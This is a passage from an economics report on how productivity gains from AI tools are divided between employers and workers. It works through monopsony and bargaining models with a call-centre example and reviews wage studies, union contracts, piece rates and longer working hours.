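An elasticity of 5 is higher than most estimates. Caldwell and colleagues collected 73 studies and found a median of 1.9, which would mean a markdown of 53%. Results depend heavily on the method. According to *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025), studies that directly relate a firm's employment to its wages typically imply that workers receive 58% of their marginal product, while another estimate puts wages only about 12% below it. The elasticity is also higher over longer periods,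 since people need time to change jobs. In one study that Caldwell and colleagues describe, it was between 1 and 2 in the short run and 4 to 6 in the long run.

The lowest estimates are hard to believe as a guide to pay. In an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people choose small tasks, researchers randomly varied the pay for labelling images and found an elasticity of about 0.1. Under the formula, those workers would receive 9% of what their work was worth. Kline points out that estimates of employers' power often imply implausibly large profits. Caldwell and colleagues warn that firms also consider minimum wages, fairness, bargaining and how hard people work, so the formula may not describe what they pay.

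### How the $6 is divided

The tool raises a novice's marginal revenue product from $24 to $30, while an expert's stays at $36. The novice's wage then depends on what happens to the elasticity of labor supply to the employer.

| Elasticity after the tool arrives | Markdown | Novice's wage | Novice's share of the $6 | Expert's wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | $27.27 | 121% | $32.73 |
| 5 (unchanged) | 20% | $25.00 | 83% | $30.00 |
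| 3 | 33% | $22.50 | 42% | $27.00 |
| 2 | 50% | $20.00 | 0% | $24.00 |
| 1.5 | 67% | $18.00 | −33% | $21.60 |

If the elasticity stays at 5, the markdown does not change, and the novice's pay rises by 25%, the same percentage as the value of the work. An employer with monopsony power therefore does not necessarily keep the whole gain.

If the elasticity falls to 2, the firm keeps all $6. Below 2, the novice earns less than before the tool, despite working faster. Experts lose even more because their work is worth the same as before, so any increase in the employer's power over them lowers their pay.

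However, with a constant elasticity of 5, a firm that raised pay from $20 to $25 while others did not would end up with about three times as many novices, who could resolve about four times as many cases. If the client does not have that many cases, an extra novice is worth less than $30 and the firm will stop raising pay before it reaches $25.

The elasticity may also fall because the firm pays more. Kline shows that pass-through depends on how the elasticity changes with the wage, and that many studies assume it stays constant. Suppose instead that potential novices' outside options are spread evenly upwards from $16 an hour, so that each extra dollar of pay brings in 25 more novices. At $20 the firm has 100 novices, and the elasticity is 5, as before. Once a novice is worth $30 an hour to the firm, the most profitable wage is $23. The firm then has 175 novices and earns $7 an hour on each,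 or $1,225 in total, compared with $1,200 at either $22 or $24.

The novice now gets only half of the $6, even though nobody's outside option has got worse. The elasticity has fallen to 3.3 because an increase of 25 novices is a smaller percentage of a larger workforce.

In this version, the wage is always halfway between what a novice is worth to the firm and the lowest outside option. Novices would earn $25 only if their outside options also improved by $4 an hour. If those options worsened by $6 an hour, pay would stay at $20 and the elasticity would be exactly 2.

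### More offers or fewer

AI could raise the elasticity by making each worker useful to more employers. The easier entry that Hosseini and Lichtinger predict would have this effect. According to Caldwell and colleagues, considering more employers tends to make a worker more responsive to pay. An experiment with Uber drivers supports this. When Uber offered some of them higher earnings per trip for a week, those who could also drive for its rival Lyft responded much more strongly.

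For example, when an AI tool enables a shop worker to do call-centre work, call centres as well as shops want to hire that worker. This weakens shops' power over the worker's pay, even if the worker never leaves. The same tool may not weaken call centres' power over the pay of novices who already work there, because most of those novices' other possible employers were already call centres.

AI could also lower the elasticity. If every call centre needs fewer novices to handle the same cases, a novice who wants to leave will find fewer vacancies. Each call centre can then hold pay down without losing many people, even though the number of call centres has not changed. Azar and colleagues cite earlier research in which workers' decisions to leave depended less on pay when jobs were scarce. When US employers were short of staff after the pandemic, low-paid workers became more responsive to pay.

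### Pay in exposed jobs

Azar and colleagues tested whether pay and employers' power to set it have changed in US jobs exposed to AI. They covered industries that rely on office and knowledge work, including information, finance, professional services and administrative support (which officially includes outsourced call centres).

They used the US government's survey of wages by occupation and industry from 2018 to 2025, and data from Revelio, a company that compiles online CVs, professional profiles and job adverts. The Revelio data runs to June 2026 and also shows when people change employers.

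They used each job's AI exposure from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so that later changes in the work could not affect it. They then compared how pay had changed since 2022 in more and less exposed jobs, within the same industry in the government data and within the same firm in Revelio's data. Before 2022, pay in both groups had moved similarly.

The table compares jobs at the 90th percentile of exposure with jobs at the 10th, after subtracting any difference that already existed in 2022.

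| Measure of pay | Year | Difference in more exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Median hourly wage, government data | 2025 | −4.9% |
| Advertised pay | 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting pay, all new positions | 2026 | −10.8% |
| Starting pay, junior positions | 2026 | −7.5% |
| Starting pay, mid-level positions | 2026 | −3.2% |
| Starting pay, senior positions | 2026 | −1.8% (not significant) |

These changes are relative, so pay in exposed jobs may have risen in dollars, but by less than in other jobs. Advertised and starting pay fell further, probably because new offers adjust sooner. The difference in starting pay was about 4% in 2023 and has grown every year since, while the difference in the government data shrank from 6.7% in 2024 to 4.9% in 2025.

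The overall 10.8% fall in starting pay is larger than the fall at any level of seniority, so part of it probably comes from a change in the mix of new positions, or from differences between the samples, rather than from lower pay for the same kind of position. The pattern by seniority is also less settled than the table suggests. In an earlier version of the study, *AI Is Already Eroding Wages*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2025) compared exposed firms with unexposed ones and found that starting pay fell nearly as much for mid-level workers (5.9%) as for juniors (6.3%).

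In the current version, starting pay fell for junior workers of all ages, and the estimated drop was largest for those over 40, so the fall is not limited to beginners.

Starting pay fell most in the information industry, and it fell more than twice as much at firms with over 250 employees as at those with fewer than 50. The study found no significant effect in administrative support, the industry of the running example, so it provides no evidence that AI has lowered pay there.

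Employment did not change significantly in the government data, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of 10% or more in highly exposed jobs.

### Fewer people changing jobs

If exposed workers have fewer good offers, fewer of them should change employers, and Azar and colleagues found that fewer did. The share of workers who left their employer each year fell by 3.0 percentage points in highly exposed jobs relative to less exposed ones. The share who left and started another job within 90 days fell by 2.8 points, or 29% of its earlier level, while the share who left without soon finding another job hardly changed.

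People leave less often at every level of seniority, including senior positions, where starting pay did not fall significantly. They may be staying because they like their jobs more, but the lower pay for newcomers suggests that they have few better offers.

Azar and colleagues then estimated how strongly pay affects workers' decisions to leave. Simply comparing pay with departures could mislead, because a firm that is losing workers may raise pay in response. They therefore predicted a firm's pay in a worker's occupation from how generously it pays in other occupations.

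On average, the *separation elasticity* was −2.27. If a firm pays 1% more, its workers become about 2.27% less likely to leave, so a yearly leaving rate of 15% would fall to about 14.7%. Higher pay also attracts recruits. The usual shortcut is to assume that recruitment responds to pay as strongly as leaving does, which doubles the figure:

*e* = 2 × 2.27 = 4.54

markdown = 1 / 4.54 = 22%

A novice worth $24 an hour would then earn $19.67, very close to the $20 in the call centre.

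Doubling the separation elasticity is only an approximation. It assumes, among other things, that firms are neither growing nor shrinking, which is doubtful for exposed jobs after 2022. Caldwell and colleagues describe a study of a large company that had to raise pay in parts of London. The company's separation elasticity was −1.6 and its recruitment elasticity was about 3. Adding their magnitudes gives 4.6 and a markdown of 22%, whereas doubling the separation elasticity gives 3.2 and a markdown of 31%.

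Azar and colleagues repeated the calculation for five levels of exposure, before and after ChatGPT. In the last column below, we apply the wage formula to their results to estimate how much the lower elasticity would have changed pay if the value of the work had stayed the same.

| AI exposure | *e* before | *e* after | Markdown before | Markdown after | Expected change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
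| Lowest fifth | 3.7 | 2.7 | 27% | 37% | −7.4% |
| Second fifth | 4.0 | 2.6 | 25% | 38% | −9.4% |
| Middle fifth | 4.6 | 2.9 | 22% | 35% | −9.6% |
| Fourth fifth | 5.3 | 3.2 | 19% | 31% | −9.2% |
| Highest fifth | 10.3 | 5.9 | 10% | 17% | −6.2% |

The elasticity fell most in the jobs most exposed to AI, where the markdown grew by 75%, compared with 38% in the least exposed jobs. Azar and colleagues conclude that AI has increased employers' power over exposed workers.

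Employers had little power over the most exposed workers to begin with, so even a 75% increase in the markdown takes only 6.2% off their pay, less than in any other group. If growing employer power were the only cause, pay in the most exposed jobs should have risen slightly relative to the least exposed, but it fell. The elasticity also fell at all five exposure levels, which suggests that something affected the whole labour market, such as the general slowdown in hiring after 2022.

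Lower demand for exposed work would better explain the relative fall in pay, because it would reduce both the value of an hour's work and the number of outside offers. Azar and colleagues accept that they cannot distinguish lower demand from other possible causes, such as employers becoming choosier or workers struggling to move into less exposed jobs. They also say that the markdowns illustrate what the elasticities would imply and do not measure what workers are worth.

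### Remote work and interest rates

AI may not be the reason that pay in these jobs has fallen behind. Many of them can also be done from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) found a rank correlation of 0.77 between an occupation's exposure to AI and its suitability for remote work, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and teach, which could make firms less willing to hire them. When Lambert and Schindler looked at AI alone, it seemed to reduce the share of new hires who were junior, but most of that effect disappeared when they included remote work.

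That study is about hiring, not pay. Azar and colleagues also adjusted for remote work, using the share of an occupation's job adverts in 2021 and 2022 that offered it, and their results for starting pay changed little. In the government data, the effect of AI exposure was slightly larger without the adjustment. Remote work is therefore an unlikely explanation for their wage results. But the economist Joshua Mask studied the pay, hours and employment of new workers and found no consistent negative effects in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026).

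Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, which sells AI, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that rising interest rates explain the fall in job adverts for the occupations most exposed to AI. They show that these adverts peaked in March and April 2022, just as the US Federal Reserve began to raise rates sharply and more than six months before ChatGPT's release. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth. The economists consider these industries especially sensitive to borrowing costs.

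Azar and colleagues compared jobs within the same firm, so interest rates that hurt a whole firm cannot explain the results for starting pay. Higher rates could still hurt some jobs more than others, for example if a bank stopped a software project but kept its branches open. They therefore also ran a stricter comparison that removes any shock to a particular occupation within a firm or within a city, and the effect on starting pay became larger. That comparison relies on small differences in the mix of specialised jobs within an occupation, and something else could have affected those too.

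The timing gives some support to both sides. Starting pay in exposed jobs was already about 4% behind in 2023, and more than half of the fall in workers leaving had happened by then. Iscenko and Curto Millet note that OpenAI launched the business version of ChatGPT only in August 2023, and that at the end of that year fewer than 10% of large US businesses planned to use AI in production within six months. AI is therefore a poor explanation for much of the early change. But the gap in starting pay more than doubled between 2024 and 2026, as firms adopted better tools. That growth is harder to attribute to interest rate rises that began in 2022.

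### Weights, estimated wages and actual use

The size of the effect in the government data depends on how jobs are weighted. Azar and colleagues weighted some jobs more heavily to make the more and less exposed groups easier to compare. The average difference in pay from 2023 to 2025 was 4.6% with these weights and about 1.3% without them. The smaller difference was still statistically significant.

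The starting wages in Revelio's data are partly estimates. Few CVs state a salary, so the company predicts one from job adverts, salary websites, visa applications and a government survey. If the errors in these predictions are related to AI exposure, they could create a false fall in wages. Advertised pay does not have this problem, and it showed a fall about a quarter smaller on average. Errors in the estimated wages might therefore exaggerate the fall, but are unlikely to account for all of it.

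Azar and colleagues used AI skills listed on professional profiles in Revelio's data as a rough sign of AI use, since a job's exposure to AI does not show whether anyone in it uses AI. The fall in starting pay was more than twice as large in jobs where some workers listed AI skills as in jobs where none did. But the workers who listed these skills had starting pay 8% to 9% higher than others in the same firm, occupation and city.

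Workers with AI skills may earn more because they are more able, or better at presenting themselves. But if the skills themselves raise pay, a worker could gain from knowing how to use AI even while pay in the occupation as a whole falls behind.

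## Bargaining over the gains

An employer with the power to set wages names a figure, and each worker accepts it or leaves. But some pay comes out of negotiation. An agent with an offer from a rival can ask the firm to match it, and a union can negotiate for everyone at once. The usual economic model of such talks is

wage = outside option + *b* × (marginal revenue product − outside option)

The part in brackets is the surplus, the extra value that exists only while the worker stays with the firm. The worker's share of it, *b*, measures the worker's bargaining power and ranges from 0, where the worker earns no more than the outside option, to 1, where the firm keeps none of the surplus.

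Suppose a novice at the call centre would earn $18 an hour if the job ended, and *b* is 1/3. Before the AI tool arrives, the novice's work is worth $24 an hour, so the surplus is $6. The novice gets a third of it and earns $20.

The tool raises the value of the work to $30. What the novice then earns depends on the outside option.

| After the tool arrives | Outside option | Surplus | Novice's wage | Novice's share of the $6 gain |
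|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | $18 | $12 | $22 | 33% |
| Other employers' use of the tool raises the outside option | $24 | $6 | $26 | 100% |
| Novices become easier to replace | $15 | $15 | $20 | 0% |

With these numbers, the novice's pay rises by 33 cents for each extra dollar of value and by 67 cents for each extra dollar on the outside option. A $3 fall in the outside option therefore cancels the pay gain from a $6 rise in the value of the work.

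### One firm's tool or everyone's

If this call centre alone has the tool, the outside option stays at $18 and pay rises to $22. If a supplier sells the tool to every call centre, the rivals can afford to pay more too.

The rise in the outside option then depends on what rivals pay and how long it takes to find a job with them. Suppose a novice who loses the job can expect 90% of the usual call-centre wage, after allowing for some weeks out of work. Before the tool, the usual wage is $20, so the outside option is $18. If every call centre gets the tool and bargains in the same way, the usual wage settles at $25 and the outside option at $22.50. Pay would reach $26 only if jobs also became slightly easier to find.

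Jobs may instead become harder to find, because more people can now do the work or because firms need fewer agents. If a novice who is still worth $30 to every call centre can expect only 75% of the usual wage after losing the job, pay settles at $20 and the outside option at $15.

All of this assumes the client still pays $12 a case. If competition pushes the price down to $10, the novice's work is worth $24.80, and the first version of this calculation gives a wage of $20.67. So a novice could earn more at the only call centre with the tool than in an industry where every call centre has it and clients get most of the saving.

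A novice who retains the skill after losing access to the tool also has a better outside option, provided that rival employers can recognise the skill. This matters less if every call centre has the tool.

### How much workers usually get

Economists use the term *rent-sharing* for workers being paid more when their firm does well. *Firms and Labor Market Inequality* (Card, Cardoso and colleagues, 2018) reviews studies that match workers to their employers. In those studies, a firm with 10% more value added per worker typically paid its workers 0.5% to 1.5% more. The value of the novice's work rises by 25%, so on these estimates the novice's pay would rise by only 25 to 75 cents an hour.

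The patent study by Kline and colleagues found that workers received a much larger share, about 30 cents per dollar of surplus. They compared small US firms whose first patent application was initially allowed with similar firms whose first application was initially rejected. A valuable patent raised the firm's surplus (pay plus profit before interest, tax and depreciation) by about $12,400 per worker a year, and pay by about $3,700.

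When Kline and colleagues looked at all changes in surplus, not just those caused by patents, their estimates fell towards those that Card and colleagues reviewed. A likely reason is that many changes in a firm's results are temporary or are errors in the data, which employers do not adjust pay for. A tool that permanently speeds up work is more like a patent in this respect.

The table applies these estimates to the novice's $6.

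| Estimate | Extra pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Card and colleagues, low end | $0.25 |
| Card and colleagues, high end | $0.75 |
| Kline and colleagues, average worker | $1.80 |
| Kline and colleagues, existing staff except inventors | $2.88 |
| Kline and colleagues, all existing staff | $3.66 |
| Kline and colleagues, new hires | No detectable rise |

Existing staff, meaning people who already worked at the firm in the year it applied for the patent and stayed, earned about $7,800 (11%) more a year. The gains went mainly to men and to people in the top half of the firm's pay range. Company officers and owners who worked in the business also did well.

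Workers who left these firms gained little, which is evidence that the raises were rents. If the patent had only revealed workers' ability, other employers should have paid them more too. In Kline and colleagues' model of the raises, replacing an existing worker costs about as much as a new hire earns in a year, and existing workers captured about 73% of that cost as extra pay.

An AI assistant probably makes call-centre agents cheaper to replace, because new agents get up to speed much sooner with it. A novice agent would therefore probably get less of the gains than the staff of a small firm with a new patent.

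The results for new hires also conflict with the simplest bargaining rule, in which a new hire negotiates a share of the surplus when hired. The rule seems to fit existing employees better. If so, a novice hired before the tool was introduced might get a raise to $22, while one hired later starts at $20.

### Paying the people the tool learned from

Top performers have a separate claim when a tool learns from their work, as the assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied did.

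Suppose an expert at the call centre does work worth $36 an hour and has an outside option of $27. With the same *b* of 1/3, the expert earns $30. If rivals can use novices with the tool instead, they may offer experts less. If that lowers the expert's outside option to $24, pay falls by $2 to $28, even though the tool may have learned from the expert's own work.

One argument for paying experts for their chats is that the chats have value beyond the cases they solve. The firm agreed to pay $30 an hour for solved cases before anyone knew that a recording of the work could make a hundred other people faster. Another argument is that the tool will need new examples as the client's product changes, and an expert who expects to lose from being copied has a reason to take a job elsewhere or stop trying to be the best.

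Such payments might not cost much. If the firm employs 100 novices and 20 experts, the tool adds $600 an hour to the value of the novices' work. A tenth of that would give each expert $3 an hour, more than the $2 they lost.

There are several objections:

- The firm has already paid for the work, and employment contracts commonly give the employer the rights to what staff produce.
- Nobody can easily measure one person's contribution. If the developer removed a single expert's chats from the training data, the tool would probably work just as well.
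- Other people contributed too, including customers, the authors of the manuals, and weaker agents whose failed chats showed the model what to avoid.
- General chatbots also narrow skill gaps, as in the writing experiment by Noy and Zhang, without any special training on the best performers' work.

The first objection rests on the current contract, which the parties can change. The second and third are good reasons not to pay each expert a royalty, but a shared fund would avoid most of the measurement problem. The last objection is the most serious because it limits how much the chats are worth. If an ordinary chatbot would have raised novices to 2.5 cases an hour, and training on experts' chats adds only another 0.1, the experts' contribution is worth $1.20 per novice hour, not the full $6.

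Even a good claim is hard for one expert to enforce alone. An expert who refuses to be recorded changes little, since the firm can record the 19 others. Once the firm has the recordings, it doesn't need to pay for them. The experts would have real bargaining power only if they negotiated together before the training.

### Screenwriters and training data

US screenwriters negotiated collectively. During their 2023 strike, the Writers Guild of America demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts or serve as source material, and that studios not train AI on members' work, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

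The guild largely won the first part. Under the 2023 contract, AI does not count as a writer and its output is not "literary material", according to WGA East's *Artificial Intelligence*. This protects pay because writers who share a credit also share the payments for reruns, so a studio that could credit AI might have paid the human writer less. The trade publication HR Dive reports that writers may use AI if the company consents, but that the company can't require them to. Studios must also disclose when material they give writers contains AI output, according to *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers' Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023).

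The guild only reserved the right to argue that the contract or the law forbids AI training on scripts. Its 2026 agreement requires a studio to notify the guild in writing when it licenses scripts for AI training, and to discuss the licence if asked, "including remuneration, if any" (WGA, 2026). The studios did not agree to pay writers for this use, which had been a key demand, according to Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026).

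The duty to notify is also narrow. It applies only when an unaffiliated company pays the studio for the licence and uses the scripts to train a commercial system open to the public. A studio that trains a private model on its own scripts does not have to give notice under this clause. Members approved the contract on April 24 (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*), and it runs until May 2030.

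Support agents will probably find it harder than screenwriters did to get a guaranteed payment for training data. Screenwriters could not get one, even though they have a strong union, their names are on their work, and they already receive money when a studio reuses it.

### Pay and jobs in call-centre contracts

Call-centre unions have so far won more on pay and job security. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) represents about 9,000 staff under one AT&T contract, most of them in shops, call centres and customer service, according to AT&T's *Mobility Orange Bargaining* (2026). The table compares that contract and one at Verizon with the two screenwriters' contracts. It draws on CWA's *2026 Orange Contract Summary of Tentative Agreement* (2026), CWA District 1's *2026 Contract Extension Between CWA and Verizon* (2026), WGA East's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA* (2023) and the guild's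 summary, WGA (2026).

| Contract | Pay | Staffing | Consent and notice on AI | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenwriters, 2023 | Most minimums up 13.0% in three steps | Minimum number of writers | No compulsory use; disclosure of AI material | Right to object |
| Screenwriters, 2026 | Most minimums up 10.9% in four steps | Rule on two writers during production covers more shows | As in 2023 | Notice of some licences; talks about payment |
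| AT&T Mobility, 2026 | Up 15.6% in four steps | Guaranteed share of calls; limits on layoffs | None in the summary | None in the summary |
| Verizon, 2026 | Up 17.6% by 2030 | At least 280 call-centre hires; higher share of support calls | None in the summary | None in the summary |

None of these raises depends on how much AI saves. Verizon's profit-sharing payment comes closest to a formula for sharing gains. It is at least $1,200 a year, or $4,300 for people hired since late 2012, but these minimums do not rise if AI makes the company more profitable.

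The AT&T contract also shows how a union can set the experience premium. Its pay scale for Premier Service Consultants, a customer-service role, has 13 steps. The 2026 contract raised the first step from $600 a week to $720 and the top step from $1,056.50 to $1,130.50, so the top step went from paying 76% more than the first to paying 57% more. Later raises apply fully to the top step, partly to the steps in between, and not at all to the first, so the gap should grow back to about 73% by 2029.

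The summary does not link these changes to AI. But on a scale like this, a tool that helps beginners catch up neither raises their pay nor lowers veterans' pay. The employer can still respond by sending work elsewhere, but the guaranteed share of calls makes that harder. AT&T must bring the share to at least 12% by the end of 2026 and 13% in 2029. If the company falls short, it cannot impose layoffs unless call volume drops sharply or it has other serious economic reasons.

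This protects workers better against outside contractors than against AI. If AI resolves most problems before a customer reaches a person, 12% of the remaining calls may be very little work. A sharp drop in calls also lifts the limit on layoffs.

### Notice, consent and a seat at the table

US union contracts that mention AI mostly give workers information or a say. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports that about 38% of union members said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance. Rules requiring employers to notify workers were the most common, and rights to see the collected data the least.

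CWA's *It's in Your Contract* reports that Microsoft must notify the union when AI affects its members' work, that Frontier Communications in California has agreed on a process for introducing AI tools, and that 58 newsroom contracts include language on AI. NABET-CWA's *CWA Legacy T Members Ratify New Contract With AT&T* reports that a contract at AT&T creates a joint committee on AI's effects.

CWA's *Identifying and Addressing Workplace AI* (2026) distinguishes *decisional bargaining*, which covers whether and how the employer will use a tool, from *effects bargaining*, which covers only the consequences, such as changes to jobs or working conditions. Decisional bargaining gives workers more power over pay because they can ask for a raise in return for agreeing to the tool. In effects bargaining, the employer can go ahead without the union's agreement, so the union has less to offer.

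Unions may also have priorities other than pay. CWA reports that in a survey of unionised call-centre workers by Cornell and McMaster universities, many AI tools were associated with more stress and more intense work, though some complemented agents' skills. If a novice resolves 30% more cases but finds the job much more tiring, part of a $2 raise only compensates for the extra fatigue.

German law gives employees a stronger right to be consulted. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer must reach agreement with the works council that its employees elect before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. An assistant that records and scores every chat would normally fall under this rule. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. A council can use this right to get training or limits on individual scoring. The right is a less direct route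 to higher wages, because unions and employers usually negotiate pay levels separately.

### Have these clauses worked?

Some contract safeguards on AI are enforceable. Journalists at POLITICO won an arbitration case after management introduced AI tools without following the safeguards in their contract, according to CWA. The case doesn't show that those safeguards raised anyone's pay.

The evidence on whether unions protect jobs is weak. CWA's *The Union Difference in Telecom Builds on Past Fights Over Workplace Technology* reports that AT&T employees without union representation were three times as likely to face job losses since 2022 as those with it. But the two groups do different work. Those without representation include software developers, human resources staff and managers, and AT&T might have cut more of those jobs even if all its employees had been in the union.

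A better test would compare similar call centres with and without an AI clause, before and after they adopted the same tool. Many of these clauses are only a few years old, and the AT&T and Verizon contracts date from 2026, so the effect on pay is not yet known.

### Could stronger bargaining slow adoption?

A firm may not buy a tool if it expects workers to get most of the gain. Suppose the call centre must spend $3 per novice hour on setup and training, on top of the AI fee, before it negotiates pay. The outside option stays at $18. If *b* is 1/3, the firm keeps $4 of the $6 gain and comes out $1 ahead. If a union has raised *b* to 2/3, the firm keeps only $2 and loses $1, so it does not adopt the tool, even though the $6 gain is twice the cost of setup and training.

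Economists call this a *hold-up problem*. The two sides can avoid it if they agree in advance to subtract the firm's costs before dividing the rest. With *b* at 2/3, the novice would then get $2 of the remaining $3 and the firm $1, so both would gain. The union has to trust the firm's cost figures, which is one way rights to information could affect pay.

The problem is also smaller when rivals already have the tool. If rivals' offers have raised a novice's outside option to $24, a call centre without the tool would have to pay novices everything they bring in, so it has a strong reason to adopt it even if workers will get most of the gain.

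The effect on hiring depends on how much work there is. In the earlier example, where each extra dollar of pay attracts 25 more novices, the firm's most profitable wage with the tool was $23, and it employed 175 novices. If a union negotiated $25, 225 people would want the job, and each would still bring in $5 an hour more than their pay. The firm would hire them all if the client had enough cases, although its margin would fall from $1,225 an hour to $1,125. If the client had no more cases to send, the higher wage would only give the firm another reason to automate or use contractors.

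Protection against layoffs could also discourage hiring, as strict dismissal laws may have done in some countries since ChatGPT's release. A union can respond by negotiating over hiring too. CWA, for example, got Verizon to commit to hiring at least 280 call-centre staff.

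## Hourly pay, output targets and freelance rates

An AI tool can raise a novice's output within weeks, but a union contract may set pay terms for years. Until the terms change, the existing pay scheme determines who gets the gain.

### One novice, several pay schemes

Under hourly pay, the call centre gets the whole $6 from the first day, and the novice can share in it only by working less. A novice who still resolves 2.0 cases an hour now needs only 46 minutes to do so and could rest for the other 14. The firm would then be $1.20 an hour worse off than before, because it would be paying for a tool that brings in no extra revenue.

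The firm could instead pay a *piece rate*, a fixed amount for each case. At $10 a case, the novice and the expert earned the same $20 and $30 an hour before the tool arrived. With the tool, the novice earns $26 an hour and the firm still makes $4, so the novice gets the entire gain until the firm cuts the rate. A cut to $7.69 a case returns the novice to $20 and lowers the expert's pay to $23.08, although the expert gained nothing from the tool.

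A bonus for outperforming colleagues can also cost experts money. Suppose the firm pairs each novice with an expert, pays both $18.75 an hour, and adds $12.50 an hour for whoever resolves more cases that week. If the expert wins nine weeks in ten, the novice averages $20 an hour and the expert $30. The tool shrinks the expert's lead from 1.0 case an hour to 0.4, so ordinary bad luck is more likely to erase it. If the novice now wins three weeks in ten, the novice's average rises to $22.50 and the expert's falls to $27.50. The novice's raise comes entirely from the expert, and the firm keeps the $6.

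| With the tool | Novice's hourly pay | Expert's hourly pay | Firm's gain on one hour of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $20.00 | $30.00 | $6.00 |
| Hourly pay, novice keeps the saved time | $20.00 | $30.00 | −$1.20 |
| $10 a case | $26.00 | $30.00 | none |
| $7.69 a case | $20.00 | $23.08 | $12.92 |
| Bonus for beating a colleague | $22.50 | $27.50 | $6.00 |

### Why a faster worker might hide it

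A novice on a piece rate has a reason to hide how much they can produce if they expect their employer to respond to higher output by cutting the rate. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*, and it also arises when employers respond by raising output targets. The managers whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues interviewed warned of this problem with bonus targets.

Suppose the call centre reviews its $10 rate after a month. It will cut the rate to $7.69 if novices average 2.6 cases an hour, but it will not notice a rise to 2.2. Novices who work at full speed earn an extra $6 an hour for one month and nothing extra after that. If they hold back to 2.2 cases an hour, they earn an extra $2 an hour for as long as the $10 rate lasts, and they can rest for nine minutes of every hour. The two choices earn the same extra money over three months, and after that holding back pays more.

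Holding back works only if the other novices do it too. If enough of them work at 2.6, the firm cuts the rate for everyone, and a novice who stays at 2.2 earns $16.92. Anyone who plans to leave within three months, or hopes for a promotion, has a reason to work at full speed. An employer that supplies the tool can also see who uses it, so holding back unnoticed is easiest for people who use their own chatbot.

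People who conceal their use of AI often do so to protect their reputation. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers rated other workers and earned more if the person they were then paired with was accurate. They had no financial reason to care about AI use itself, yet they penalised it. Following three more AI recommendations hurt a worker's rating slightly more than giving one wrong answer. One woman interviewed for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) thinks it best not to tell older colleagues about her faster method, because they look down on AI.

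Some freelancers have a motive closer to the ratchet effect. According to *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), many use AI quietly because they want to finish more jobs and fear that clients would undervalue the work or withhold future contracts. A client who learns that a job took one hour instead of three may well ask for a discount. But this doesn't show that employees hold back output for fear of a higher target, which would be hard to observe because those who do it successfully look like people AI hasn't helped.

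### An order to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within 12 months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its goal in the tenth month.

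He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09. The range is wide because part of the increase reached all developers at the same time, and the researchers could not tell how much of that part came from AI. The order itself seems to have had little effect on output, which barely changed when the company announced it. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with further use.

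The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers met the target without splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain only a little of the increase in output. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The time between their first and last recorded actions of the day grew by about 40 minutes. These figures probably overstate the extra time worked, because each additional pull request leaves another timestamp.

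He and colleagues do not report whether the developers' pay changed when their output doubled. If salaries stayed the same, the company's salary cost per pull request fell by about half. Some of that saving went to the AI supplier, since monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856, or about $19 per pull request, in April 2026.

The count of pull requests also leaves out the work of reviewing them. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company coped mainly with automated review. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. A piece rate for merged pull requests would have paid only the authors for the extra output, even though reviewers also handled more.

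Such a scheme would not have especially favoured beginners either. Gains were similar across seniority levels but varied greatly with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Some of the heaviest users might have increased their output anyway.

Employers can also enforce greater AI use without rewarding it. He and colleagues cite Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company that dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. Workers in that position may gain nothing from using AI beyond keeping their jobs.

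### Longer working days

Workers on a fixed salary can also lose part of the gain by working longer. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used a US government survey in which people record how they spend one day. They compared occupations at the 75th percentile of exposure to generative AI with those at the 25th. Between 2022 and 2023, working time in the more exposed occupations rose by 3.75 hours a week relative to the less exposed ones, and leisure fell by about as much.

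Suppose a call-centre novice earns a salary of $800 for a 40-hour week. If the week grows by 3.75 hours and the salary stays the same, pay falls from $20 an hour to $18.29. A novice paid $20 an hour would earn an extra $75 a week. In data for the whole period from 2004 to 2023, Jiang and colleagues found longer hours among hourly-paid workers too, so employers probably paid for some of the extra time.

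Jiang and colleagues suggest that AI lengthens the working day partly by making an extra hour more productive and partly by helping employers monitor their staff. To test the second idea, they looked at the start of the pandemic, focusing on jobs that people could do from home. Employees more exposed to AI monitoring then worked about 2.2 hours a week longer, while self-employed people, who have no employer to monitor them, showed no such effect.

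The researchers conclude that firms, customers or both received much of the gain. Profits were higher at firms whose staff were more exposed to AI. Hourly wages were higher in occupations that AI complements, but employees in exposed jobs rated their employers slightly lower, including for work-life balance. Where employers had trouble keeping staff, the increase in the working week was 2.9 hours smaller, which is consistent with workers using their bargaining power to take some of the gain as free time. Hours also rose less where firms had more power over their customers, though this was clear on only one of two measures.

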